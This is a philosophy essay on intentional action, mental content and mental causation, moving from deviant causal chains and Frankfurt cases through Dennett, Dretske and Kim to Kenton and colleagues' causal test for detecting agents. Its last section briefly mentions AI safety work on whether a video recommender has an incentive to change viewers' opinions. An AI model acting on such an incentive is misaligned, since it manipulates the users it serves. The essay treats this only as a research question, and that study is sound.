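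The requirement of a normal range is also doubtful. Pears describes a man whose nerves are so damaged that he seldom manages to clench his left hand, but who does so intentionally when he succeeds. The second condition gives the right result, because his rare successes come about in the ordinary way. The first seems to exclude them unless we also choose the set of circumstances to suit his injury. The problem with Frankie's home run is that he does not adjust his swing to the ball at all. Its rarity is not the problem, if a great batter can hit a home run intentionally while missing most of the time.

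### Chains that run through another agent

Peacocke saw that sensitivity might not be enough. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads Peacocke's intentions from his brain and decides on a particular occasion to produce exactly the nerve impulses to carry them out. If Peacocke had intended to raise his arm higher, the neurophysiologist would have made it go higher. The movement is fully sensitive to the intention, but it seems to be the neurophysiologist's doing. Bishop called causal chains that pass through a second agent's intentional actions *heteromesial*.

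Pears had a similar case, in which a physiologist watches for the impulse in a patient's severed nerve and always reproduces it beyond the break. Pears denied that the patient moves his finger as an intentional basic action (one he does directly, not by doing something else). He allowed that a patient with a prosthetic device does, because the device is part of the patient and only the patient operates it. Another person can also complete the causal chain outside the agent's body. In a case from Di Nucci, Ian fires at Jen, and an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

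These verdicts are less secure than the verdict on the climber. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, accepts that if the scientists have pledged always to help a person achieve his own goals, whatever they want themselves, they are like a reliable prosthesis and share responsibility with him for the results. But Buckareff also quotes Bishop's remark that the movement is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of matching the first agent's intentions. It is hard to see how a pledge could make the difference if a policy does not. Perhaps a person with a faithful helper acts only indirectly, like someone who gets an assistant to open a door. If so, sensitivity is not enough for a *basic* action, but it may still be enough for doing something intentionally.

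Buckareff then applies the idea to manipulation. In an example by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason more selfishly than he otherwise would, knowing that he will then decide to kill Ms White. Pereboom uses the case to argue that people whose decisions have sufficient causes beyond their control do not decide freely. Buckareff argues that Plum does not even decide intentionally. Plum intends to make up his mind, but the causal chain from that intention to his decision passes through the intentions of the neuroscientists, who guarantee the outcome they want. On Buckareff's account, an exercise of intentional agency must start with an intention that arises within the agent in response to reasons, and the agent must guide the process until the intention is carried out. Replacing the neuroscientists with a programmed device in Plum's head would not make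 his decision intentional, because the device would carry out its designer's intentions.

Peacocke's case is not similar enough to support this. His neurophysiologist replaces the link between intention and movement, while Plum's neuroscientists strengthen a motive and leave him to reason from it. Pereboom stipulates that Plum's states and actions keep the "counterfactual dependencies characteristic of genuine agency". If someone slipped a drug into Plum's coffee that made him selfish for an hour, and he used the hour to plan and commit a murder, we might excuse him, but we would not deny that he killed someone on purpose. Barry sides with Buckareff on a similar case, in which a hypnotist makes Marti want to impress him and she buys him hockey tickets. Barry says that she does not buy them intentionally. But Marti knows what she is buying and why, and would presumably keep her money if she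 learned that the game was cancelled. It seems better to say that she buys the tickets intentionally but not freely.

### The intervener who never acts

Requiring sensitivity to reasons can also seem too strong. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) challenged the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something, say kill Smith, but would rather not reveal his own involvement. If Jones were about to decide against killing Smith, Black would manipulate Jones's brain so that he decided to do it and did it. But Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

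Jones clearly kills Smith intentionally. Yet if his reasons had been different, Black would have made his body move in much the same way. Black is a backup cause, like Billy, who waits to throw his rock in case Suzy does not throw hers. If an action were intentional only when it would not have happened without the agent's reasons, Jones would not be acting intentionally, which is absurd.

Davidson discussed the example in *Freedom to Act*. He replied that it depends on Jones whether he does the thing *intentionally*. Had Black stepped in, the same thing might have happened, but Jones would not have done it intentionally. This seems true, but it cannot help to define intentional action. Davidson points out that on his theory it is a logical truth that nobody acts intentionally without the relevant attitudes.

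Black is as much a problem for the guidance account as for the sensitivity account. The coasting driver guides his car because he could intervene effectively if he needed to. Jones could not, because Black would step in if he tried to stop. Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that Frankfurt's two papers are incompatible, though for a different reason. If Black took over, Jones would no longer be guiding his behaviour, so he would not be the one who killed Smith. Jones could therefore have avoided killing Smith, and the example does not refute the principle about responsibility. Di Nucci adds that on the guidance view Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, because he retains the power to step in. This is a strange result, since Black is to blame for standing ready to force a killing but has not killed anyone.

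John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed the most influential solution. They said we should ask how the mechanism that actually produces the action would respond to different reasons. In Jones's case, that mechanism is his ordinary practical reasoning. To test it, we hold fixed that this mechanism operates and that Black stays out, and then suppose that Jones had a strong reason to spare Smith. If he would recognise such reasons in an intelligible pattern, and would act on at least some of them, the mechanism is *moderately reasons-responsive*. Fischer and Ravizza were explaining responsibility, but the same approach lets us keep sensitivity to reasons as a condition on intentional action. It also gave the right answer about Suzy and Billy, where we held fixed that Billy did not throw.

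The climber still fails this test, since the mechanism that loosens his hands is a fit of nerves, which would not have responded to the latch. The faithful neurophysiologist still passes, because he is part of the mechanism that actually operates and responds to whatever Peacocke intends. Looking at the actual mechanism therefore deals with Black but not with second agents who do intervene. For those cases we need a further account of which mechanisms belong to the agent.

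The main objection to Fischer and Ravizza is that their test depends on how we describe the mechanism. If we describe what moved Jones as "reasoning that gave no weight to Smith's life", then no appeal to Smith's life could have moved him while that mechanism was held fixed. If we describe it as Jones's brain together with Black's equipment, it would have led to the killing whatever reasons he had. Fischer and Ravizza want a description between these two, but admitted that they had no general rule for finding it. In practice we can often tell which mechanism is at work, just as we can tell that a coasting car's brakes work without deciding exactly where the braking system ends. But a theory meant to settle hard cases, such as Plum's, cannot depend on our already agreeing about the mechanism.

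Carolina Sartorio rejects the appeal to what the mechanism would have done. In *Replies to critics* (2018), she defends the view that freedom depends only on the actual causes of what we do, and that these causes include *absences* of reasons. On this view, Jones kills Smith partly because he wants Smith dead and partly because certain reasons to hold back are absent. Black's readiness makes no difference, since it causes nothing. This avoids having to pick out a mechanism, but it does not avoid deviance, because an absence, like a desire, has to cause the movement in the right way. The absence of a safety latch, for example, might unnerve the climber and so cause his hands to loosen.

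## Where intentionality comes from and whether it causes action

The standard theory explains actions by beliefs, desires and intentions, which can rationalise an action only because they are about things. The climber wants to be rid of a weight and believes something about a rope, but it is not obvious how the state of some cells in his brain could be about a rope. Daniel Dennett's answer was based on how well we can predict a system by treating it as rational. Fred Dretske gave an opposed answer, based on how the system's internal states came to control its movements.

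### Predicting from the intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We take the *design stance* when we assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

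Dennett gave rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. By default, we assume it believes the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Most of us don't know how many people in a room wear glasses, though we could count them, because we don't care. Attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how it arose, and that explanation involves mostly true beliefs. If a man believes something false because Jones told him it was true, he is still right that Jones told him so. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the like, and add whatever the system believes is a means to them.

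Suppose we overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. We assume that he wants the dinner to go well and now believes that it needs wine. So we predict that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Dennett imagined a Martian who makes the same prediction from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. We can make the prediction without knowing anything about the intersection, which would look like magic to the Martian.

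Robert Nozick had used such Martians to raise an objection. If they could predict everything we do without ascribing beliefs to us, then perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited intelligence. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They might predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

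Dennett concluded that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, having a particular belief just means that the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour includes that belief.

This threatens to count everything as a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would not move and picked the belief and desire to fit. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define an interpretation as an imagined environment, together with a goal, for which the system's policy would be optimal. They prove that every system has at least one, though it may be trivial. So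 the difference between believers and other systems has to be how much we gain by interpreting them this way, and AI researchers have devised a measure of whether a system is easier to predict as an agent or as a device.

We gain very little by attributing beliefs to a thermostat. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects that a single kind of mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that we might attribute to beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposes a "unity condition", on which intentional concepts are legitimate only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would exclude thermostats and include the stockbroker.

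Dennett preferred to treat the difference between a thermostat's states and real beliefs as one of degree. A thermostat's states are barely about heat, because the same device, attached to other equipment, could control the speed of a train or the water in a tank. If we gave it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest dealer, its internal workings would suit fewer other jobs, and it would become more definite that its states are about the temperature of a room. Dennett saw no moment in this process when real beliefs suddenly appear.

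### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked what it means for a pattern to exist when nobody has noticed it. He printed several rectangles of 900 dots, each made by drawing five black bars and adding random noise, more in some than in others. We can always transmit a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits if there is little noise, but if there is a lot, the list of exceptions is so long that we save nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it.

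Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. One could in principle build a computer out of patterns in this grid, using about ten trillion cells, and program it to play chess. We could work out its future cell by cell. But if we realised that it was playing chess, we could predict White's next move by working out the best one. This takes far less work but is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. According to Dennett, we make the same trade-off when we predict each other's behaviour. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to try to do so by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

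Because real patterns can be noisy, two of them can fit the same data. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently but predict her behaviour about equally well overall. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss his error as noise, just as Brown dismissed his own error about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

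This is hard to accept because we ordinarily think that Ella either had formed the intention to kill herself or had not, and on the standard theory the intention must exist to cause what she does. In *True Believers* Dennett called such ties practically negligible for creatures as complex as people. That makes the problem rare but leaves Ella's case unresolved.

### The machine that looks everything up

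Ned Block thought that no amount of good behaviour could guarantee a mind. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he pointed out that two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. He imagined programmers listing every one in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and storing the list in a machine. When we type a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When we reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, and prints its fourth, and so on.

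The machine would reply sensibly to whatever we typed, so it has the right counterfactual behaviour as well as the right actual behaviour. But in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

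Block argued that a robot could have every human behavioural capacity by the same method. If its senses had a limited resolution, it could receive only finitely many sequences of stimulation in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) describes a similar case, in which a human body has a radio link in place of a working brain. A computer on Mars receives the signals from its nerves, looks up what a normal person with that history of stimulation would do, and sends instructions back to the muscles. The body would walk, talk and duck when we threw bricks at it. The intentional stance would work on it perfectly, yet there seems to be no reasoning behind what it does, either in the body or on Mars.

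Block himself roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require a list of 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this practical problem does not matter, because if having a mind *consists* in behaving in certain ways, then a mindless thing that behaves in those ways must be impossible, not just impractical. Someone might add the condition that the system must not rely on such an explosive search. But that is a condition on the system's internal workings, and Block was arguing that such a condition is needed.

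*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different defence, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This seems right about a machine that runs out of things to say after an hour. But Block let the programmers make the list as long as they liked, so it could cover a human lifespan.

Dennett replied by questioning the point of such examples. In *Get Real* (1994) he compared beliefs with magnets. Magnets attract iron and have a certain internal alignment. If we ask physicists whether something with only one of these features would be a magnet, they will say that finding such a thing would give them much more important worries than what to call it, because their whole theory depends on the two features going together. Dennett likewise held that a brain full of sawdust could not have beliefs, and that if he met a plausible believer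 of that sort, his theory of mind would fail.

This is a sensible attitude for a scientist, but it is also a retreat from Dennett's original claim that being predictable in the right way is *all there is* to having beliefs. He now claims only that we will never meet anything that is predictable in the right way without having suitable insides, which Block could accept. In the same reply, Dennett admitted that his critics Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne were probably right to find a contradiction among his statements about behaviourism. If we accept the weaker claim, what a system would do in other circumstances is excellent evidence that its states are about something, but we still need an account of what it is for a state to be about something.

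### The rat and the light

Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from indication. One state indicates another if, given the normal background conditions, it occurs only when the other does. If a state *C* in a rat's visual system occurs only when a certain light is on, *C* indicates that the light is on. This does not yet make *C* a belief, because beliefs can be false, whereas if *C* occurs when the light is off, it does not indicate that the light is on.

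Now the rat is in a box where pressing a bar produces food only while the light is on. At first *C* has no connection with pressing. The rat sometimes presses the bar by accident, and gets food only if *C* is present. Gradually its brain changes so that *C* makes it press the bar. A state that came and went regardless of the light would not have acquired this power, because pressing in response to it would not have reliably produced food. So learning has recruited *C* to control the rat's movements *because* of what *C* indicates. Dretske held that *C* thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. Things can fail to perform their functions, so if a reflection later produces *C* while the light is off, *C* misrepresents the light as being on.

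The trained rat pressed the bar at that moment because the light came on and produced *C*, which is the *triggering cause*. *C* makes the rat press the bar, instead of grooming or running away, because *C* indicated the light during training, which is the *structuring cause*. Dretske illustrated the distinction with a computer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the reason moving the mouse has that effect. In a structural causal model, the corresponding difference is between setting a variable's value and replacing an equation.

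Dretske wanted structuring causes because he worried that the content of a belief might play no causal role in action. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the words she is singing has nothing to do with the shattering. Beliefs might likewise move our limbs by their physical properties alone. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's remark that, on this view, being a belief is as irrelevant to the action as a brick's having been made in Hoboken is to the breaking of a window. In the rat's case, what *C* indicates does play a role, since it explains how *C* came to control the rat's paw. A biologist can still explain every muscle contraction in terms of nerves, because that answers the other question.

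The account applies only to behaviour that an individual has learned. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, and the state that makes them dive indicates that a bat is near. But Dretske denied that a moth dives *because* of what this state indicates. Its genes wired it to dive, and would have done so even if it had never come near a bat. Natural selection explains why most moths now have such genes, but not why this particular moth is wired as it is.

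It is also unclear exactly what *C* represents. Whenever the rat got food, the light was on, food was available, and a certain pattern of light was falling on the rat's retina. This is a version of the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head cause a certain state, why does it mean *dog* and not *dog or blow to the head*? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with the best-known form of the problem. Dretske's appeal to functions excludes some wrong answers, such as the reflection, which never helped the rat get food, but it does not distinguish between conditions that were always present together.

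Dretske's account also has a problem with timing. During training, *C* indicated the light but did not yet have the function of doing so, because it acquired that function by being recruited. So the indication shaped the rat's brain, and the representation seems to have arrived too late to have any effect. Dretske's defender can point out that the connection will fade if *C* stops indicating the light, since pressing will stop producing food. This helps explain why the connection lasts, but the cause is again the indication rather than the representation.

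### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to work on a paper. Davidson thought that Swampman could not have any thoughts or mean anything by his words. Swampman cannot recognise anyone, for example, because he has never met anyone before.

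Dretske's theory also implies that Swampman has no beliefs, since no process of learning has recruited his internal states to do anything. Many philosophers take this as a refutation, because Swampman will duck if we throw a brick and can give a sensible reason for ducking. He is as easy to predict from the intentional stance as Davidson was, so on Dennett's account he has beliefs from the start.

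Dretske accepted that Swampman would at first have no beliefs, and tried to make this less strange. Suppose a freak storm assembled an exact copy of a car, except that the needle on one dial never moved. We would call the fuel gauge broken in an ordinary car, but nothing is broken in the storm's car, because nothing gave that dial the function of measuring fuel. Ruth Millikan, who also explains content by history, holds that something counts as a heart because of what its ancestors did, not because of its shape. Another defence is that Swampman can learn, so within days or weeks some of his states would acquire functions of their own. But this still leaves him with no beliefs on his first afternoon, when he seems to be discussing philosophy.

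Dennett didn't think we should take the case seriously. He compared it to asking whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were identical to one atom for atom, a question a biologist would assume was a joke.

Dennett may be right that we needn't decide what to call Swampman, but the example is still a problem for Dretske's view of explanation. Swampman reaches for a glass of water exactly as Davidson would have. The structuring causes are different, since Davidson learned to do this and a bolt of lightning wired Swampman to do it. Yet if we ask why either of them reached for the glass *just now*, the same answer seems right for both, and it cannot mention a history that only one of them has.

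### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that mental states may have no effects, whatever gives them their content. Let *M* be the rat's state of representing the light as on, and let *N* be the neural state that *realises* it, meaning roughly that the rat is in *M* by being in *N*. Kim refined the following argument over several decades.

1. *M* is not identical to *N*, because other neural states could have realised *M*.
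2. The rat cannot be in *M* without being in some neural state that realises it, and being in *N* is enough for being in *M*.
3. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of the rat's paw therefore has one, which we may take to be *N*.
4. No event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, unless it is a case of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit the victim's heart together.
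5. Actions are not normally overdetermined in this way.
6. Therefore *M* does not cause the movement of the paw.

Davidson hoped to avoid such conclusions by holding that each mental event is a physical event, so the two cannot compete. But we can still ask whether the event moves the paw because it is mental or only because it is neural, which is the same question the soprano example raises. Kim advised giving up the first premise wherever possible and identifying mental states with the physical states that play their causal role. Philosophers who want to keep that premise have mostly attacked the fourth.

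### Causes as difference-makers

In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for her to peck so, by the exclusion argument, its being red did not cause the peck. But it is surely more accurate to say that she pecked because it was red, since she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. He suggested that mental states are related to their neural realisers rather as red is to scarlet.

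Christian List and Peter Menzies made this idea more precise in a 2009 paper on the exclusion principle. They said that one condition makes a difference to another if two counterfactuals are true: if the first condition held, the second would hold, and if the first did not hold, the second would not hold. When both conditions actually hold, we have to check the first counterfactual in slightly different situations as well as the actual one.

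Suppose our rat could be in any of four neural states, N1 to N4. It is actually in N1. N2 and N3 are slight variations on N1, while N4 is much less similar to it.

| Neural state | Represents the light as on? | Presses the bar? | Uses its left paw to press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | yes | yes | yes |
| N2 | yes | yes | no |
| N3 | yes | yes | no |
| N4 | no | no | no |

Representing the light as on makes a difference to whether the rat presses the bar. In each of the first three rows it represents the light as on and presses, and in the last row it does neither. Being in N1 does not make this difference, because if the rat had not been in N1, it would have been in N2 or N3, the closest alternatives, and would still have pressed.

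The results are reversed when we ask why the rat used its left paw. The rat could easily have represented the light as on and used its right paw, so representing the light as on fails the first test. N1 passes both tests, because without it the rat would not have used its left paw. If N4 had been as close to N1 as N2 and N3 were, N1 would have failed to make a difference to whether the rat pressed only to the extent that N2 and N3 were still live alternatives. If N4 had been the closest alternative, both N1 and the representation would have made a difference to whether the rat pressed.

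So if causes are difference-makers, the fourth premise does not always hold. A sufficient neural cause need not exclude a mental one, and in some cases the mental state is a cause while its realiser is not. Which cases these are depends partly on how much brains can vary without changing what the animal does, which is an empirical question.

Dennett made a similar suggestion in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean is much more useful for predicting the size of the crowd than its typography. Dennett thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power. This doesn't hold in general, since a falling barometer predicts storms without causing them. But the sign also passes a better test that Dennett mentioned, in which we change the sign and see what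 happens.

Kim replied that difference-making is not enough for causation, because a real cause has to *produce* its effect. Difference-making also seems unnecessary. In Frankfurt's example, Jones's reasons were clearly among the causes of his killing Smith, although Black would have made him do it without them. And it would be odd to deny that N1 causes the pressing at all, since we could presumably make the rat press the bar by inducing N1 with an electrode.

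We may do better to treat proportionality as a guide to which cause to cite. The representation and N1 would then both be causes of the pressing, and the representation would usually be the better one to cite. This still answers Kim's argument. Two assassins can each kill without the other, so it would be a coincidence if they fired together. But it is no coincidence that *M* and *N* occur together, because being in *N* is a way of being in *M*.

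### Whether we can intervene on a mental state

James Woodward's theory of causation seems well suited to this defence. Roughly, on this theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must not affect the second variable by any route that bypasses the first. For example, if doctors testing a pill tell the patients which of them received it, the news alone might make some of them feel better, so the test does not show that the pill works.

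Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that mental states fail this requirement. We cannot change whether the rat represents the light as on without changing its neural state. The neural state also causes the pressing, and it isn't an effect of the representation, so every attempt to intervene on the representation affects the paw by another route. If we hold the neural state fixed to block that route, we can't change the representation. Woodward's theory then seems to imply that mental states cause nothing.

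Woodward replied, most fully in 2015, that we should hold other causes fixed only if they could vary separately from the one we are testing. The doctors can give out the pills without the news, but nobody could change what the rat represents and leave every detail of its brain as it was. An intervention on a mental state is therefore allowed to change its realiser too. This looks like good scientific practice, since someone testing whether heating a gas raises its pressure does not try to keep the motion of the molecules constant. Lewis's requirement that causes and effects be distinct is a similar restriction.

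Baumgartner replied in 2013 that under the revised theory, mental causation is compatible with the evidence but no evidence can support it. If only neural states caused anything and mental states merely accompanied them, every experiment would come out just as it does now. He seems to be right. But the same is true of temperature and pressure, and few people conclude that heating a gas might have no effects. Experiments can still show whether changes in what an animal represents are systematically followed by changes in what it does, across many differences in its neural states.

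None of this shows that a state's *content* helps cause action. The table would have given the same results if its second column had been headed "Is in state *C*?", with nothing about what *C* represents. For Dennett there is no further question about content, because being about the light just is having a place in the pattern that connects lights, food and pressing. We could not change what the state was about without changing the pattern. Dretske thinks there is a further question, and that the answer depends on what we want to explain. If *C* had not indicated the light during training, the rat would not now be disposed to press the bar when *C* occurs. But given that it *is* so disposed, its history makes no difference to whether it presses. A duplicate of the rat that had just formed by chance in a swamp, with no history of training, would press the bar as soon as the light came on.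 If the bar then stopped producing food, the duplicate would learn to stop pressing it, as the original would.

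## The causal criterion: agents adapt when their actions have different effects

The trained rat and its duplicate would both stop pressing a bar that no longer produced food. Kenton and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as the criterion for agency, so we can identify the rat as an agent without knowing what its internal states represent or how it came to have them.

AI safety researchers draw causal diagrams of AI systems to work out what a system has an incentive to do, such as whether a program that recommends videos has an incentive to change its viewers' opinions. Each diagram labels some variables as decisions and others as goals, and researchers often assume that the labels are right. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, asks how we could know that such a diagram is accurate. Kenton, Kumar and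 colleagues wanted a way to find out by experiment which variables an agent controls and what it controls them for.

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They started from Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons". For example, a firm chooses a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably choose a different one. Kenton and colleagues put words like "expects" and "knew" in quotation marks when they apply them to agents in general, and their criterion uses neither word.

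Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already proposed that a system is an agent to the extent that ascribing a goal to it shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the description is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The proposal also relies only on what the system actually does, which might suit some goal by accident.

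### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

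If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It may reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it may slip to the left when the cheese is on that side, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of finding the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it does better to choose right. The table gives the same calculation for other values of *p* and *q*.

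| Change | *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| Ice carries it either way at random | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no difference |

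The advantage of choosing right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is positive if *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will therefore switch sides if we move either number across one half, but not if we move both. In the last row, the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, so it has no reason to adapt, because nothing it does affects its chance of finding the cheese.

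A small change may also make no difference to what the mouse does. If *p* falls to 0.6, the mouse still finds the cheese 58 percent of the time by choosing right, so it should keep choosing right. An experimenter who tried only this change might wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice. To test for adaptation, we need changes large enough to alter which action is best.

### Variables and their mechanisms

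A structural causal model of the mouse has three variables: the side it chooses (*D*), the side it ends up on (*X*), and whether it gets the cheese (*U*). *D* affects *X*, and *X* affects *U*. The numbers *p* and *q* describe these dependencies rather than further events. *p* governs how *X* depends on *D*, and *q* governs how *U* depends on *X*. The mouse's policy governs *D* in the same way.

Kenton and colleagues make each of these a variable too. In a *mechanised* causal model, every ordinary, or *object-level*, variable has exactly one *mechanism variable*, which specifies how that variable depends on its object-level causes. The mechanism variables for *X* and *U* are *p* and *q*, and the one for *D* is the policy.

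A causal diagram shows each direct influence as an arrow, or *edge*. Among the object-level variables, edges run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. Among the mechanism variables, edges run from *p* and *q* to the policy, because changing either number can change what the mouse does. The mouse chooses first, slips second and finds the cheese last, so these edges run from the mechanisms of later steps to the mechanism of an earlier one. Kenton and colleagues point out that this fits Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past.

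Such an edge doesn't mean that anything travels back in time. They explain where it comes from with a program that repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The machines' odds affect the payout in round one, and that payout affects the program's policy in round two. If we leave the first choice and the first payout out of the diagram, we have to draw an edge straight from the first round's odds to the second round's policy. If we then merge the rounds, so that one variable stands for the odds in both and another for the policy, we get an edge from the odds to the policy. The mouse can learn about the ice in much the same way, by slipping on it many times.

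### Changes an agent can and cannot adapt to

Suppose the mouse has learned to go right. We could make the ice more slippery from now on and let the mouse get used to it, which is an intervention on a mechanism variable. Or, in a single trial, we could pick up the mouse and put it down on the left. This is an intervention on the object-level variable *X*, and the mouse has no chance to adapt to it.

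*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which describes the framework that Kenton and colleagues adapted, distinguishes *pre-policy* from *post-policy* interventions. We predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention by changing the situation before we work out what the agents will do, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by changing it afterwards. In the paper's example, a worker who may be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm that cannot observe the worker's temperament decides whether to offer a job. Once both have settled on their policies, forcing the worker to go does not change how the firm treats a degree. But if everyone knows in advance that a lottery decides who goes, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, and the firm may hire differently.

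*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent knows about only some of the interventions. If the worker knows about the lottery and the firm does not, only the worker can adapt to it.

The causal criterion concerns changes that the agent can learn about. If somebody secretly moves the cheese one night and the mouse still goes right the next morning, this is not evidence against its being an agent. An experimenter therefore has to make sure that the system can find out about each change. People can usually just be told, but a mouse needs repeated trials.

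### What the mouse wants and what it uses

The mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese, but presumably it wants only the cheese and cares where it stands only as a means of getting it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ends from means by asking what happens when we cut a variable off from its effects. They call an edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

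1. The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* when *W* has no effect on any other object-level variable.
2. The mechanism of *V* does not respond to the mechanism of *W* when *V* has no effect on any other object-level variable.

We cut off a variable's effects by changing the mechanisms of the variables it affects so that they no longer depend on it, and we make sure that any agent involved can find out about the change.

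The edge from *q* to the mouse's policy is terminal. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off for condition 1. For condition 2, we make the ice carry the mouse left or right regardless of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, so we can conclude that it originally responded because of what its choice would bring about.

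The edge from *p* to the policy fails condition 1. We can cut off the effects of the mouse's position by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse stands. The mouse will then stop adapting to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to getting cheese. If it instead kept adapting to end up on the right-hand square, we would have evidence that it valued being there for its own sake, perhaps because that square is warmer.

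Condition 2 rules out things that vary with the world but not for the sake of any effect. Suppose a dial displays the current value of *q*. Its reading changes whenever we change *q*, but it would do so even if the dial affected nothing, so the dial is not deciding what to display.

Whether something counts as valued for its own sake depends on which variables we include in the model. The mouse may want the cheese only to survive the winter. If we added survival as a variable, survival might turn out to be the mouse's goal, with cheese as a means.

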